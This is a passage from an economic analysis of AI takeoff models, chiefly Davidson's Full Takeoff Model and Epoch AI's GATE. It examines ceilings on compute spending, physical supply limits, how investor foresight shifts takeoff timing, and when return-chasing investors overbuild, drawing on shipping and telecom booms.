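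The comparison is loose because wages pay for work done this year, whereas the ceiling applies to purchases of chips that will be used for several years. When the stock of chips is growing several-fold a year, buyers can spend much more on new chips than users pay to use existing ones. Chip purchases could therefore reach 10% of world output well before AI's share of world income reaches 10%.

Davidson's text is also inconsistent about the ceiling, setting it at 10% but then including the question "Why 30%?" and using 30% in two later calculations. The model probably uses 10%, because a training run limited to a tenth of all compute would then cost at most 1% of world output, which matches the summary.

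To estimate the largest possible training run, Davidson started from an estimate of how much computing the world's chips could do, made by Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Running nonstop for a year, the world's standalone graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations. Adding weaker processors, such as those in phones, raises the total to about 2 × 10^29. Davidson thought one developer could realistically use a tenth of this, for example by taking 30% of the world's compute for four months, though even that felt "somewhat aggressive" to him.

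Davidson's limit on spending for one training run is about four times the one in Bio Anchors, where spending levels off at 1% of the largest economy's output, or roughly 0.25% of the world's. He defends the higher limit by arguing that AI systems would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time anyone spent that much on a training run.

The ceiling on hardware research spending depends on the ceiling on compute spending. Davidson says the semiconductor industry earns about $550 billion a year and spends about $70 billion on research. He gives the ratio as six, though it is nearly eight. If chip revenue were heading for $30 trillion, a ratio of six would imply $5 trillion of research spending. He halves this because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on all research. But $30 trillion corresponds to the 30% compute ceiling. With the 10% ceiling and the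 correct ratio, research would come to about 1.3% of output, closer to the 1% in his summary.

Davidson's vagueness about these numbers makes little difference, because spending in his simulations usually grows too slowly to reach the ceilings before full automation. If spending started at the $550 billion spent on all semiconductors and grew 22% a year, it would take about 14 years to reach 10% of world output, assuming output grew 3% a year. His median takeoff lasts three years.

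### What the world spends now

Estimates of AI compute's share of US GDP range from under 1% to about 2%, mainly because they count different things. At the low end, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), from Epoch AI, estimates AI's share at about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure made up about 1.5%, up from 0.7% in 2015–2022. To estimate the AI portion, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and counted only the spending above it, along with data center construction and networking equipment. This method misses any AI computers that companies bought instead of other computers.

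Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, put the share at 1% of US GDP in mid-2025. Half of that is data centers and their equipment, and the other half is factories for chips and other electronics, which *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* leaves out.

The higher figures are based on company spending. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure was 1.4% of US GDP in 2025. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen warn that such totals include spending unrelated to AI and leave out leased data centers. Epoch AI's estimate of the US share also suggests that about 30% of the money goes abroad.

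TS Lombard estimates 2026 AI spending at about 2% of US GDP, and Goldman Sachs estimates 1.8%, according to the news site AskFuzz. Estimates of the share of world output are scarcer. TS Lombard's $800 billion is about 0.7% of world output if output is $110 trillion, the starting value in GATE, and slightly less of today's larger economy. More than 80% of that spending is in the United States.

Financial forecasters expect AI's share to level off far below 10%. Goldman Sachs projects AI spending of 2.8% of US GDP and 1.4% of world GDP in 2028, and notes that spending on earlier general-purpose technologies usually peaked between 2% and 5%. Slok reports a consensus forecast that the cloud companies will spend roughly 3% of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. Aldasoro and colleagues describe projections in which US data center spending rises from 0.5% to between 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP over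 five years.

None of these forecasts comes from a model in which AI speeds up economic growth, so their plateaus are weak evidence of what would happen in a takeoff. The forecasts reflect what investors are now planning for, which is far below Davidson's ceiling.

### Wars, railways and housing

In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz collected the peak shares of US GDP that earlier projects took. The table combines his figures with Slok's for housing and a Melius Research estimate for electrification. The site AIgazine reports the Melius estimate without saying how Melius calculated it.

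| Project | Peak share of US GDP | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War (1944) | 37.8% | Government |
| First World War (1918) | 12.3% | Government |
| New Deal (1936) | 7.7% | Government |
| Housing (2005) | 6.6% | Private buyers and lenders |
| Railways (late 1800s) | About 6% | Private investors, with public land grants |
| Electrification (1920s) | About 4% | Mostly private utilities |
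| Interstate highways (1964) | 2.0% | Government |
| Telecoms (2000) | 1.0–1.2% | Private investors |

The telecom figure makes AI look more exceptional than it is. Advisor Perspectives (2025) points out that companies outside telecoms were also buying computers and software in the 1990s, and that technology investment as a whole rose far more than AI investment had by late 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI investment had risen by about 1% of GDP by mid-2025, half the rise in the 1990s boom. Relative to GDP, investment rose over five times as much as AI's in Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s.

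The largest private boom in the table stayed below 7% of GDP, so Davidson's 10% ceiling is about one and a half times as high. Under the default settings, GATE's planner immediately sends 20% of world output to AI, more than anything in the table except the Second World War. Governments reached wartime spending levels with taxes, rationing and orders to factories, none of which a company can use.

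These shares are also for one country, while the ceilings apply to the whole world. If compute took 10% of world output and the United States still paid for 80% of it, the US would spend about $9 trillion a year, more than a quarter of its GDP. That share would be closer to what it spent on the Second World War than to what it spent on any private boom. Compute is therefore unlikely to reach 10% of world output unless many more countries pay for it.

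However, railways and houses didn't raise output nearly as much as Davidson expects AI to. He estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would make the world economy about 25% larger. If compute then took 10% of that larger economy, people would still have 12.5% more than before for everything else. A share that would have strained the US economy in 1870 could be manageable during a takeoff. But most of the gain comes after the spending, so history is a better guide to how much investors will spend at the start than to how much they could afford later.

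The companies behind the AI boom are nearing the limit of what they can invest from their own cash flow, which used to cover nearly all their investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital expenditure of five of them on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Any further rise in AI's share of output would then depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

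### Chips, memory and power

Davidson expects chip factories to limit compute before money does, which is why his growth rate after wake-up is only 22%. He found that US munitions output grew by up to 80% a year in the Second World War, but from a small base, and partly because manufacturers could refit existing factories. He doesn't think existing factories could be refitted to make the most advanced chips. Skilled workers are another constraint. TSMC's revenue grew by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021, while its workforce had been growing by only 8% a year, and he doubts that output could keep growing by 30% a year for long without faster hiring.

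AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Soto and colleagues describe it as an increasingly binding constraint as AI models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it, along with roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Soto and colleagues therefore suggest watching South Korean export prices as a sign of rising costs.

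At the ceiling, 10 percent of a world output of $110 trillion, spending would be $11 trillion a year. Equipment usually accounts for about three-quarters of a data center's cost, or about $8 trillion here. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 275 million Nvidia H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. The world would have to add about 190 gigawatts of electricity supply every year to run them, roughly a hundred times the computing capacity that OpenAI projected for itself in 2025. This is a rough estimate. Accounting for other expensive server parts would lower it and including cooling would raise it, but it would still be large.

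Epoch AI studied these limits one at a time to find out whether AI training could keep scaling up until 2030. For each limit, including power and chip manufacturing, it conservatively estimated the supply and the largest training run that supply would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is ten to a hundred times the limit Davidson calculated from the chips that existed in 2022.

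The economic models represent physical limits much more crudely. The Full Takeoff Model uses a single growth rate for chip production to represent all of them, and GATE uses a single cost curve. Neither has a separate supply of memory or electricity, so neither can show what happens when chips are plentiful but there isn't enough electricity to run them.

Chip shortages also raise prices, so each dollar buys less compute. If spending quadruples every year but suppliers can only double chip deliveries, and the chips don't improve, prices double every year. Spending would go from 0.7% to 10% of world output in a little under two years, a 14-fold increase, while the number of chips sold each year would rise less than fourfold. Davidson avoids this problem by treating dollars spent on compute as a count of chips and ignoring price rises. If prices did rise, the world would reach his ceiling sooner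 and with fewer chips. Soto and colleagues suggest that an early sign of such a shortage is capital expenditure that keeps rising while data center construction levels off.

### Reaching the ceiling

GATE starts in 2025 with compute at about 0.2% of world output, so reaching 10% requires a 50-fold rise. That takes about 2.8 years if spending grows fourfold a year, and about 5.6 years if it doubles each year. TS Lombard's estimate implies a share of 0.7% in 2026, which would need to rise 14-fold to reach 10%.

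| Growth in spending | Years for a 50-fold rise (from 0.2% to 10%) | Years for a 14-fold rise (from 0.7% to 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 2-fold a year | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.25-fold a year | 17.5 | 11.8 |

The 2.2-fold rate roughly matches the growth in spending on AI chips in the three years to 2025. The 1.25-fold rate is Davidson's estimate for the years after wake-up, and Goldman Sachs's projections for the United States imply almost the same growth in AI's share of GDP. Growth in world output would raise the ceiling in dollars and add two to three years to the slowest row.

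At the recent pace, spending would reach Davidson's ceiling around 2030. The trend could not continue much longer, because AI spending growing 2.2-fold a year would reach about two-thirds of world output by 2032, even if output grew by 3% a year. Forecasters who extend today's compute growth into the 2030s therefore have to assume that chips will be much cheaper or that AI will already have made the economy much larger.

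The two-equation model shows what happens to compute once spending hits the ceiling. Let κ be the ceiling, as a share of world output Y. Spending on compute is then κ·Y instead of s·R, so

yearly change in C = p·κ·Y − δ·C

Because κ is fixed, purchases of compute grow only as fast as output and price-performance together. In the long run, so does the stock:

g = g_Y + h

Here g_Y is the growth rate of world output. If spending quadruples every year and price-performance improves at 0.3, compute grows at about 1.69, or 5.4-fold a year. Once spending reaches the ceiling, with output growing at 0.03, compute grows at 0.33, or 1.4-fold a year. The more recent estimate of 0.4 for price-performance raises that to about 1.5-fold.

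The slowdown takes a few years because purchases are still large relative to the existing compute stock when spending stops growing. With depreciation of 30% a year, the stock's growth rate falls from 1.69 to about 0.69 one year after spending hits the ceiling and 0.48 after two years.

Better software reduces the ceiling's effect on AI's abilities. If software efficiency improves at a continuous rate of 1.1 per year, effective compute grows at 2.79 per year before the ceiling and eventually at 1.43 after it. A tenfold increase would then take about 19 months instead of ten. The difference would be larger if slower compute growth also slowed software progress.

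Some feedback remains after compute spending reaches its maximum share of world output, because AI can still raise world output, and the spending limit rises with it. Suppose 1% more effective compute adds 0.1% to world output, on top of ordinary growth. World output would then grow about 21% a year, and compute would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. AI companies' own revenue no longer affects compute, however fast it grows, because compute's share of the economy can't rise further.

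The exact ceiling on compute's share of world output matters less than whether spending reaches it before AI can do everything. Raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% would eventually make the stock of compute three times as large as it would otherwise have been. That equals about nine months of growth in effective compute at the slower pace.

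## Does takeoff speed depend on investors acting before returns arrive?

In the two-equation model, powerful AI arrives sooner if investors spend based on the returns they expect instead of the returns AI has already earned, but takeoff lasts just as long once it begins. Its length changes only if conditions change along the way, such as when spending surges or hits its ceiling, or when customers fall further and further behind what AI can do.

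### One year of foresight

In the two-equation model, companies spend s·R, a fixed multiple of current revenue. Suppose they instead look τ years ahead and spend the same multiple of the revenue they expect at that point:

yearly change in C = p·s·R(t + τ) − δ·C

Suppose also that their forecasts are right. On the steady path, revenue grows at a constant rate, g_R = ε(a + g), so revenue in τ years will be e^(g_R·τ) times today's. Looking ahead therefore has the same effect as raising the reinvestment rate by that factor. As before, a higher reinvestment rate leaves the steady growth rate g unchanged and raises the level of compute, here by a factor of e^(g_R·τ/(1−ε)). Dividing the exponent by g turns this into time:

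lead in compute = g_R·τ / ((1 − ε)·g)

With ε = 0.5, compute grows at a rate of 1.7 per year and revenue at 1.4. If investors have one year of foresight, compute reaches each level 1.4 / 0.85, or about 1.65, years earlier. At any given date, these investors have about 16 times as much compute as investors who go by current revenue, because they spend four times as much per dollar of revenue and their larger stock of compute brings in four times the revenue.

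But AI's abilities depend on effective compute, and in this model software improves at the same pace whatever investors do. Effective compute grows at a + g, which is 2.8, so a 16-fold advantage in chips is worth exactly one year. The growth rates cancel in the general formula:

lead in effective compute = τ·ε / (1 − ε)

| Revenue elasticity (ε) | Spending per dollar of revenue, compared with no foresight | Lead in compute from one year of foresight | Lead in effective compute |
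|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 times | 0.95 years | 0.43 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 1.26 years | 0.67 years |
| 0.5 | 4.1 times | 1.65 years | 1.00 years |
| 0.6 | 8.2 times | 2.19 years | 1.50 years |

The evidence suggests that ε is roughly between a quarter and a half. In that range, a year of foresight by investors brings a given level of AI forward by four months to a year. The lead would be longer if extra compute also sped up software research.

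The formula assumes that ε is constant and that spending has no ceiling, and both assumptions are doubtful. The world is on course to spend about 0.7% of its output on AI in 2026. Sixteen times that is 11%, above Davidson's ceiling of 10%. But investors have been spending well ahead of revenue for years, so the 2026 figure probably already includes some of that lead.

The formula also doesn't show how quickly the lead builds up. If investors suddenly started looking a year ahead and could buy chips at ordinary prices, they would gain half of the lead (measured in logarithms) in about five months. That would require compute to grow almost 50-fold in the first year, which no chip industry could supply. With the adjustment costs in *GATE*, the eventual lead is the same, but gaining half of it takes about two years.

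### Why dates move more than takeoff length

In Davidson's median estimate, effective compute must rise ten-thousandfold to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. If takeoff means that rise, it lasts 3.3 years at a growth rate of 2.8 per year. If investors have, since long before takeoff, been acting on returns a year before they arrive, effective compute reaches both the start and end of this range a year earlier, so takeoff still lasts 3.3 years.

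The table compares that case with two others. All three use ε = 0.5 and one year of foresight, and they leave out AI's help with research and its effect on world output.

| What happens | Takeoff with no foresight | Takeoff with one year of foresight | Takeoff starts earlier by | Full automation comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors look ahead from long before takeoff, with no ceiling | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 1 year | 1 year |
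| Investors start looking ahead when takeoff begins, with no ceiling | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | Not at all | About 1 year |
| Investors look ahead from long before takeoff, but spending reaches its ceiling during takeoff | 4.2 years | 5.1 years | 1 year | About a month |

If investors start anticipating future returns when takeoff begins, the whole surge in compute happens during takeoff. The 2.3-year figure assumes they can buy chips at ordinary prices. If adjustment costs were steep, part of the surge would come too late to speed up takeoff.

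The ceiling case assumes that investors with no foresight would reach the spending ceiling halfway through takeoff, after effective compute has risen a hundredfold. Investors who look ahead reach it about two years sooner, with only about a twentieth as much effective compute. Once both groups reach the ceiling, they can spend only the same fixed share of world output, so the early lead fades. Foresight makes takeoff start a year earlier but barely brings full automation forward, so takeoff lasts longer.

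If investors who had been looking a year ahead went back to basing their spending on current revenue just as takeoff began, takeoff would last about 4.3 years instead of 3.3. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI trends might break before 2030, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating much of its own research.

Investors' foresight matters most when AI has to improve a lot before its revenue rises. In *GATE*, the largest training run has to grow more than two hundredfold before AI can do any new tasks. If revenue stayed flat until then, investors who went by current revenue would keep spending the same amount. Compute would grow only as fast as chips improved, and effective compute would take almost four years to rise two hundredfold. If investors kept compute growing at 1.7 because they expected later revenue,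 it would take less than two years.

All of that difference comes before takeoff, so it affects when takeoff starts. Takeoff itself may well be faster if investors waited for returns. Revenue rises steeply once AI starts doing new tasks, which lets these investors raise spending quickly while they are still far below the ceiling. Investors who looked ahead have already made much of that increase.

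Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains that a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that are similar to dangerous ones but not dangerous. It also leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. Early spending gives people less time to prepare before takeoff. If it also leaves less room for spending to grow later, it gives them more time during takeoff.

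### Early and late wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model has no investors who forecast revenue, but its wake-up date, when spending speeds up, plays a similar role. Wake-up can come early, while AI can still do little, or late, if investors wait until AI's value is obvious.

Davidson assumes that wake-up comes before takeoff begins. He acknowledges that this may not be true but thinks it very likely, because AI would add so much to world output by the 20% mark. So his estimates of takeoff speed already account for investors acting before most of the returns arrive.

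His growth rates give a rough idea of what happens if investors wait for returns. If spending on the largest training run kept growing at its slower pace from before wake-up, while chips and software improved as usual, effective compute in that run would grow about 76% a year, half the 153% rate after wake-up. Each year investors waited after AI passed the 20% mark would therefore add about six months to takeoff.

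Takeoff can also take longer if investors wake up to AI's potential too early, because that leaves less room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. In 2022, Davidson estimated that the largest run could grow by 1,000 to 10,000 times before reaching its limit, and he expected this room to shrink to 10 to 100 times by 2030.

| Room left for the largest run at the start of takeoff | Time to cross the ten-thousandfold gap |
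|---|---|
| A hundredfold or more | 6.0 years |
| Tenfold | 8.9 years |
| None | 11.8 years |

These times follow from Davidson's growth rates of 153% while there is room and 78% afterwards, which count only the money and researchers that people put in. He warns that such rates are too high for the start of takeoff and too low later, when AI does much of the research. His full simulation includes AI's help and gives a much shorter median takeoff. Open Philanthropy reports a median of three years, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports 3.6 years, counting only the runs that reach full automation before 2100. Including AI's help would probably make the differences in the table smaller too.

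The timing of investment matters most when the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation is small. If full automation needed only a hundred times more effective compute, and developers increased the largest training run's share of the world's chips a hundredfold in one year, takeoff would last about ten months. Davidson thinks an increase that fast is conceivable, but his own guess is much slower. If developers had already raised that share as far as possible before takeoff began, takeoff would last almost six years.

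In this model, full automation generally arrives sooner when investors act early, but takeoff may be slower. This fits Davidson's experiments in which a shorter takeoff went with later full automation. Takeoff is fastest when investors have only just started to act as it begins and still have many chips to redirect.

The model's published averages can't confirm these figures. The *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website runs the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from the values Davidson thinks plausible, and gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100. Because the difficulty of building the AI varies from run to run along with investors' behavior, the spread in takeoff length doesn't show how much investment contributed to it.

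### What doubt does in GATE

GATE's planner is the extreme case of an investor who acts on expected returns, so comparing its choices with and without the uncertainty add-on should show how much foresight matters.

The most useful published numbers come from Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*. With the default settings, the planner puts 24% of world output into AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. (That is a little more than in Epoch's earlier *GATE* announcement.) They then turned on two add-ons together:

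- a research wedge of 10, which makes the planner undervalue research
- uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can automate everything

With both the wedge and uncertainty included, initial investment fell to around 15% of output. The wedge alone reportedly barely changes initial investment, so most of the drop probably comes from uncertainty, though there is no figure for uncertainty alone. Epoch AI's impact report for 2025 describes more than a fifth of output going back into AI even under uncertainty. The 15% may be lower because it includes the wedge, or because the planner's beliefs were different.

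A 50% chance that AI will stall at 30% of tasks therefore cuts spending by a little over a third. That is a small drop for such a serious doubt, probably because stalling at 30% is still very profitable in *GATE*. Potlogea and Ho report that economic growth can exceed 20% a year under the default settings once AI does 30% of tasks, so even the disappointing outcome pays for a great deal of compute. A harsher test would give the planner a good chance that the first big investment achieves nothing, but the add-on can't do that because every path it considers starts out the same.

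Even the doubtful planner invests about twenty times the share of output that the world is expected to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible explanations:

- AI companies may keep only a small part of the benefit.
- Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits.
- Physical tasks may need robots, at an unknown cost.
- People may be slow to believe in a future very different from the past.
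- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Potlogea and Ho aren't sure which matters most, but they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. The gap seems at least as good a reason to doubt that real investors behave like the planner. They themselves consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

Another GATE run combined both add-ons with a third, which stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. World output grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive (more than 30% a year) around full automation. These figures don't show how doubt affects takeoff speed, because they give growth at a certain level of automation but not when AI reaches that level. The restriction on workers also reduces output directly, whatever investors do.

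Neither Potlogea and Ho nor the model's documentation gives the time from 20% to 100% automation with uncertainty on and off. According to the documentation, Epoch AI planned to release a sensitivity analysis. In the meantime, it named the settings that mattered most in its own experience:

- the compute needed for full automation
- the range of compute over which automation happens
- the returns to hardware and software research

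The list doesn't include the planner's beliefs, its patience or the adjustment costs. The *GATE* paper likewise says that the speed of automation depends mainly on the range of compute between automating the first new tasks and the last. This is some evidence that investors' foresight has a limited effect on takeoff speed, but it rests on the developers' experience with the model, and no published test backs it up.

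Doubt could even make the later part of takeoff faster. In Potlogea and Ho's setting, the planner stops doubting as soon as AI can do more than 30% of tasks, because full automation is then the only possible outcome. If the planner then raised spending toward what a confident planner would choose, the increase would come early in takeoff, as it does in the two-equation model when investors start looking ahead at the last moment. Real investors may not become certain so abruptly, and adjustment costs would spread out the increase.

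### Waiting for construction and customers

Foresight matters more when data centers take time to build. Suppose a company commits money to a data center based on its current revenue, and the data center opens d years later. Today's new compute then reflects revenue from d years ago, and the lead formula applies with τ = −d. At ε = 0.5, a two-year wait puts effective compute two years behind where it would be if data centers opened immediately. Investors avoid this delay if they budget for the revenue they expect on opening day and can buy chips at opening-day prices.

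A company adds to the delay if it also waits a year to see its results before committing to a two-year project, because its investment is then based on revenue that is three years old when the project opens. Compared with a company that invests based on the revenue it expects at opening, its effective compute is three years behind at ε = 0.5, two years behind at 0.4, and about 15 months behind at 0.3.

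GATE represents construction time as a higher price for buying compute quickly. The compute still arrives at once, so a planner who is confident enough can always pay to avoid the wait. In reality, more money can't buy chips that factories lack the capacity to make. Davidson gives the example of someone trying to spend $100 billion on AI chips when Nvidia's yearly data center revenue was about $10 billion. The buyer would have to settle for other chips that are much worse for AI. The Full Takeoff Model does separate the chips that factories make each year from the total stock, which lags behind when production speeds up. Davidson says this makes takeoff slightly slower.

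For early investment to speed up takeoff, chip makers also have to plan ahead. If AI developers plan two years ahead but chip makers wait for firm orders before building new factories, the developers' extra spending mostly raises chip prices. Takeoff speed may therefore depend more on how far ahead companies plan across the whole supply chain than on how far ahead any one investor plans.

Any constant delay, including one in adoption, shifts the dates of takeoff without changing its length. If customers always pay for a new ability a year after AI acquires it, revenue is always a year behind and the growth rate stays the same.

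But Davidson expects customers to fall further behind as AI improves, with deployment taking about ten years. With ε = 0.5, a ten-thousandfold rise in effective compute would eventually raise revenue a hundredfold. Over ten years, that is growth of about 58% a year. Investors who spend a fixed share of current revenue could then increase compute only about 2.1-fold a year instead of 5.5-fold, and takeoff would take about 4.6 years instead of 3.3. For these investors, the relevant elasticity is based on what customers pay, and it could be much lower than the elasticity based on the value of AI's work.

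To keep to the 3.3-year pace, other investors would have to look further and further ahead, until by the end of takeoff they were paying for compute based on revenue nearly seven years away. That is hard to justify when a chip lasts only about three years, the average in the supercomputer data that *GATE* uses. Investors might still pay for training runs whose results outlast the chips, or to keep rivals from getting ahead. But investors who expect each chip to earn back its own price can count only revenue that arrives during the chip's lifetime, so slow adoption would hold them back even if their forecasts were perfect.

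Davidson considers a case where adoption delays get shorter as AI improves, so AI's effect on the economy grows faster than its abilities. Revenue would then rise steeply late in takeoff, and investors who had waited for it would catch up. In a recorded Epoch AI discussion of AI in 2040, either Jaime Sevilla or Yafah Edelman says that AI has spread extraordinarily fast so far and that the obstacles people expected haven't appeared. If customers start paying for new AI abilities sooner, investors gain less by acting before revenue arrives.

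## When do investors who chase returns overbuild?

Spending ahead of revenue speeds up AI progress only if the revenue arrives. Investors who judge future returns by recent growth will have ordered too much compute if growth slows while their data centers are still under construction, even if demand never falls.

### Two years of orders

Suppose demand for computing starts at 100 units and grows 50% a year, to 150 and then 225. After that it grows only 10% a year. New capacity takes two years to build, and a fifth of existing capacity wears out each year. Investors assume that the growth they have just seen will continue. When demand is 225, in year 0 of the table, they order enough capacity to meet demand of 225 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 506, in year 2. Demand that year is only 272.

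| Year | Demand | Capacity | New orders, arriving two years later | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 150 | 150 | 158 | 100% |
| 0 | 225 | 225 | 236 | 100% |
| 1 | 248 | 338 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 272 | 506 | 5 | 54% |
| 3 | 299 | 405 | 99 | 74% |
| 4 | 329 | 329 | 109 | 100% |

From year 1 on, the investors in the table correctly expect 10% growth and order only what they will need, but their orders from year 0 still arrive in year 2 and leave them with too much capacity. Even with no new orders, capacity would take two more years to fall below demand, dropping to 405 in year 3 and 324 in year 4, when demand would be 329. A chip maker whose sales had been growing 50% a year would sell nothing in year 1, although people were using more computing than ever.

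The peak excess depends on the two growth rates and the construction time. Capacity in year 2 is (1.5 / 1.1)^2 = 1.86 times demand. It would be 1.36 times demand with a one-year delay and 2.5 times with a three-year delay.

Faster growth makes the error larger. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose investors built for two more years of that growth. If demand only doubled each year, capacity would end up at 2.7 times demand. If demand grew 10% a year, capacity would end up at nine times demand. At the two-equation model's depreciation rate of 0.3, the excess would last about a year in the first case and about five and a half years in the second.

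Orders would fall somewhat even if everyone forecast demand correctly. Buyers need new capacity to meet growth in demand and to replace what wears out, so their purchases depend on how fast demand is growing as well as on its level. Economists call this the accelerator principle. In the example, raising capacity from 150 to 225 in a year takes 105 units of new equipment, and raising it from 225 to 248 the next year takes only 68. Sales to these buyers drop by more than a third even though demand rises by 10%.

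The same arithmetic applies to AI chips. If the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, chip sales would fall the next year if the stock grew less than 1.5-fold. A drop in chip sales is therefore weak evidence of overbuilding unless many of the chips already sold are also idle.

### Ship owners who forget their competitors

Investors in cargo ships have been through many such cycles, which are well documented. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) studies the ships that carry iron ore, coal and grain, using monthly data from 1976 to 2011. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to build, about as long as a chip factory, so owners have to guess shipping rates years ahead.

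In 2001, a five-year-old ship of a common mid-sized type rented for $5,325 a day and sold for $14 million. By December 2007, such a ship rented for $61,000 a day and sold for $89 million. Owners responded by ordering new ships, and outstanding orders rose from less than 10% of the existing fleet at the end of 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. Someone who bought a ship in December 2007 lost 76% in a year, and by 2011 rents and prices were almost back to their 2001 levels.

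High ship rents don't last. Rents are closely correlated with their level a month earlier, but the correlation with their level a year earlier is only 20%. Buyers still paid as if high rents would continue. Greenwood and Hanson found that ship prices varied about six times as much as they would have if buyers had expected rents to return to normal at the usual speed. When ship earnings were one standard deviation above average, the return over the next two years was about 17 percentage points lower. Large orders for new ships also predicted low returns.

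Greenwood and Hanson reject the idea that buyers knew returns would be low and accepted it, because their estimates of the expected return over the following year, beyond what safe government bonds paid, go as low as −43%. Ship earnings also became more volatile after booms, so careful investors should have demanded higher returns then.

Greenwood and Hanson instead propose that owners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships their competitors will order in response. Greenwood and Hanson estimate that about 68% of a jump in demand remains after a year, whereas owners act as if 80% will, and that owners foresee only about half of their competitors' response. Neither mistake explains enough on its own. For example, an owner who overrated demand but foresaw everyone else's orders would expect the new ships to bring rents down, and so wouldn't pay much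 extra for a ship.

Investors who underestimate how much their competitors will build can cause a glut even when they forecast demand correctly. In 1983, when rents were very low, many shipowners ordered new ships because they expected trade to recover. It did recover in 1984, but so many new ships arrived that rents hardly rose, and the slump lasted until 1986.

AI companies could easily make this second mistake. If five companies each have 20% of the market and each builds enough to serve 30%, they will together have 50% more capacity than the market needs, even if all five predict its total size correctly. AI companies may know more about their competitors' plans than ship owners do, because a few very large companies buy most AI chips and announce their spending plans, while hundreds of firms own these ships, with about five each on average. Chips also wear out within a few years, while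 a ship lasts about 25, so a glut of chips should clear much sooner.

### Building until demand runs out

A crash can also happen when nobody makes a mistake. Zeira (1997), in *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes*, considers a company whose dividends grow for a while and then stop growing, at a date no one knows in advance. Suppose dividends grow 20% a year, investors want a 10% return, and each year there is a 25% chance that growth ends for good. A share is then worth about 18 times its dividend while growth continues. When growth ends, its price falls 45%, to ten times its dividend, even though the dividend hasn't been cut. The earlier price was reasonable because growth might have lasted much longer.

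Zeira applies this to an economy in which extra capital is useful only up to some unknown limit. Companies add capital as fast as they can until they reach the limit. They notice it immediately and stop, so they don't overbuild, but share prices overshoot and then crash.

Companies also overbuild in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004). They know what each customer will pay but not how many customers there are. As long as they sell everything they can produce, they learn only that the market is at least that large. They keep adding capacity until it exceeds demand. The price of the product then collapses, and they scrap the excess capacity.

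This model also explains why optimism can grow until just before a crash. Barbarino and Jovanovic assume that most new markets turn out small and a few turn out enormous, so a market that has become large is more likely to be one of the enormous ones. With the numbers they fitted to the telecom industry, a market that has reached any given size has about a two-in-three chance of turning out to be at least twice that size.

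The risk of overshooting then depends on how much capacity an industry adds at once. With the same numbers, an industry that expands capacity by 10% in a year has about a 5% chance of passing the limit that year, compared with about 50% for one that expands 3.3-fold. This is only a rough guide for AI, because Barbarino and Jovanovic had no data on how large new markets become and chose the number to fit telecom share prices and sales. They also assume the product never changes, whereas better AI creates new customers.

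A company might also build more than it expects to need because running out is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that too much capacity could lead to losses and financial stress, while too little could make AI services worse or unreliable. Which risk matters more depends on profit margins. Suppose an hour of computing costs a company $2 and earns $20 if a customer wants it. Each extra chip is worth buying if there is more than a 10% chance that a customer will need it, so the company should have spare capacity about nine times out of ten. If competition cuts the price to $3, the company should build less and have spare capacity only a third of the time. This overbuilding is deliberate, but it still leads to fewer orders when demand is lower than expected.

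### The telecom boom

Capital spending on US telecom networks grew about 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, while the cost of adding bandwidth fell about 54% a year. Each year's spending could therefore buy about 2.8 times as much new bandwidth as the previous year's, close to the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. Demand would have had to grow about that fast to fill the new networks. At some companies, more than 90% of the optical fiber ended up "dark", carrying no signal.

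The delay in telecom also matches the worked example. Barbarino and Jovanovic cite an estimate of 24 months for a large telecom project. Telecom shares crashed harder than most in 2000, and industries whose share prices fell further over the next year also tended to lose more sales. This bust was therefore worse than the worked example, in which customers never buy less. However, a glut can reduce sales in dollars by lowering prices, even while customers use more.

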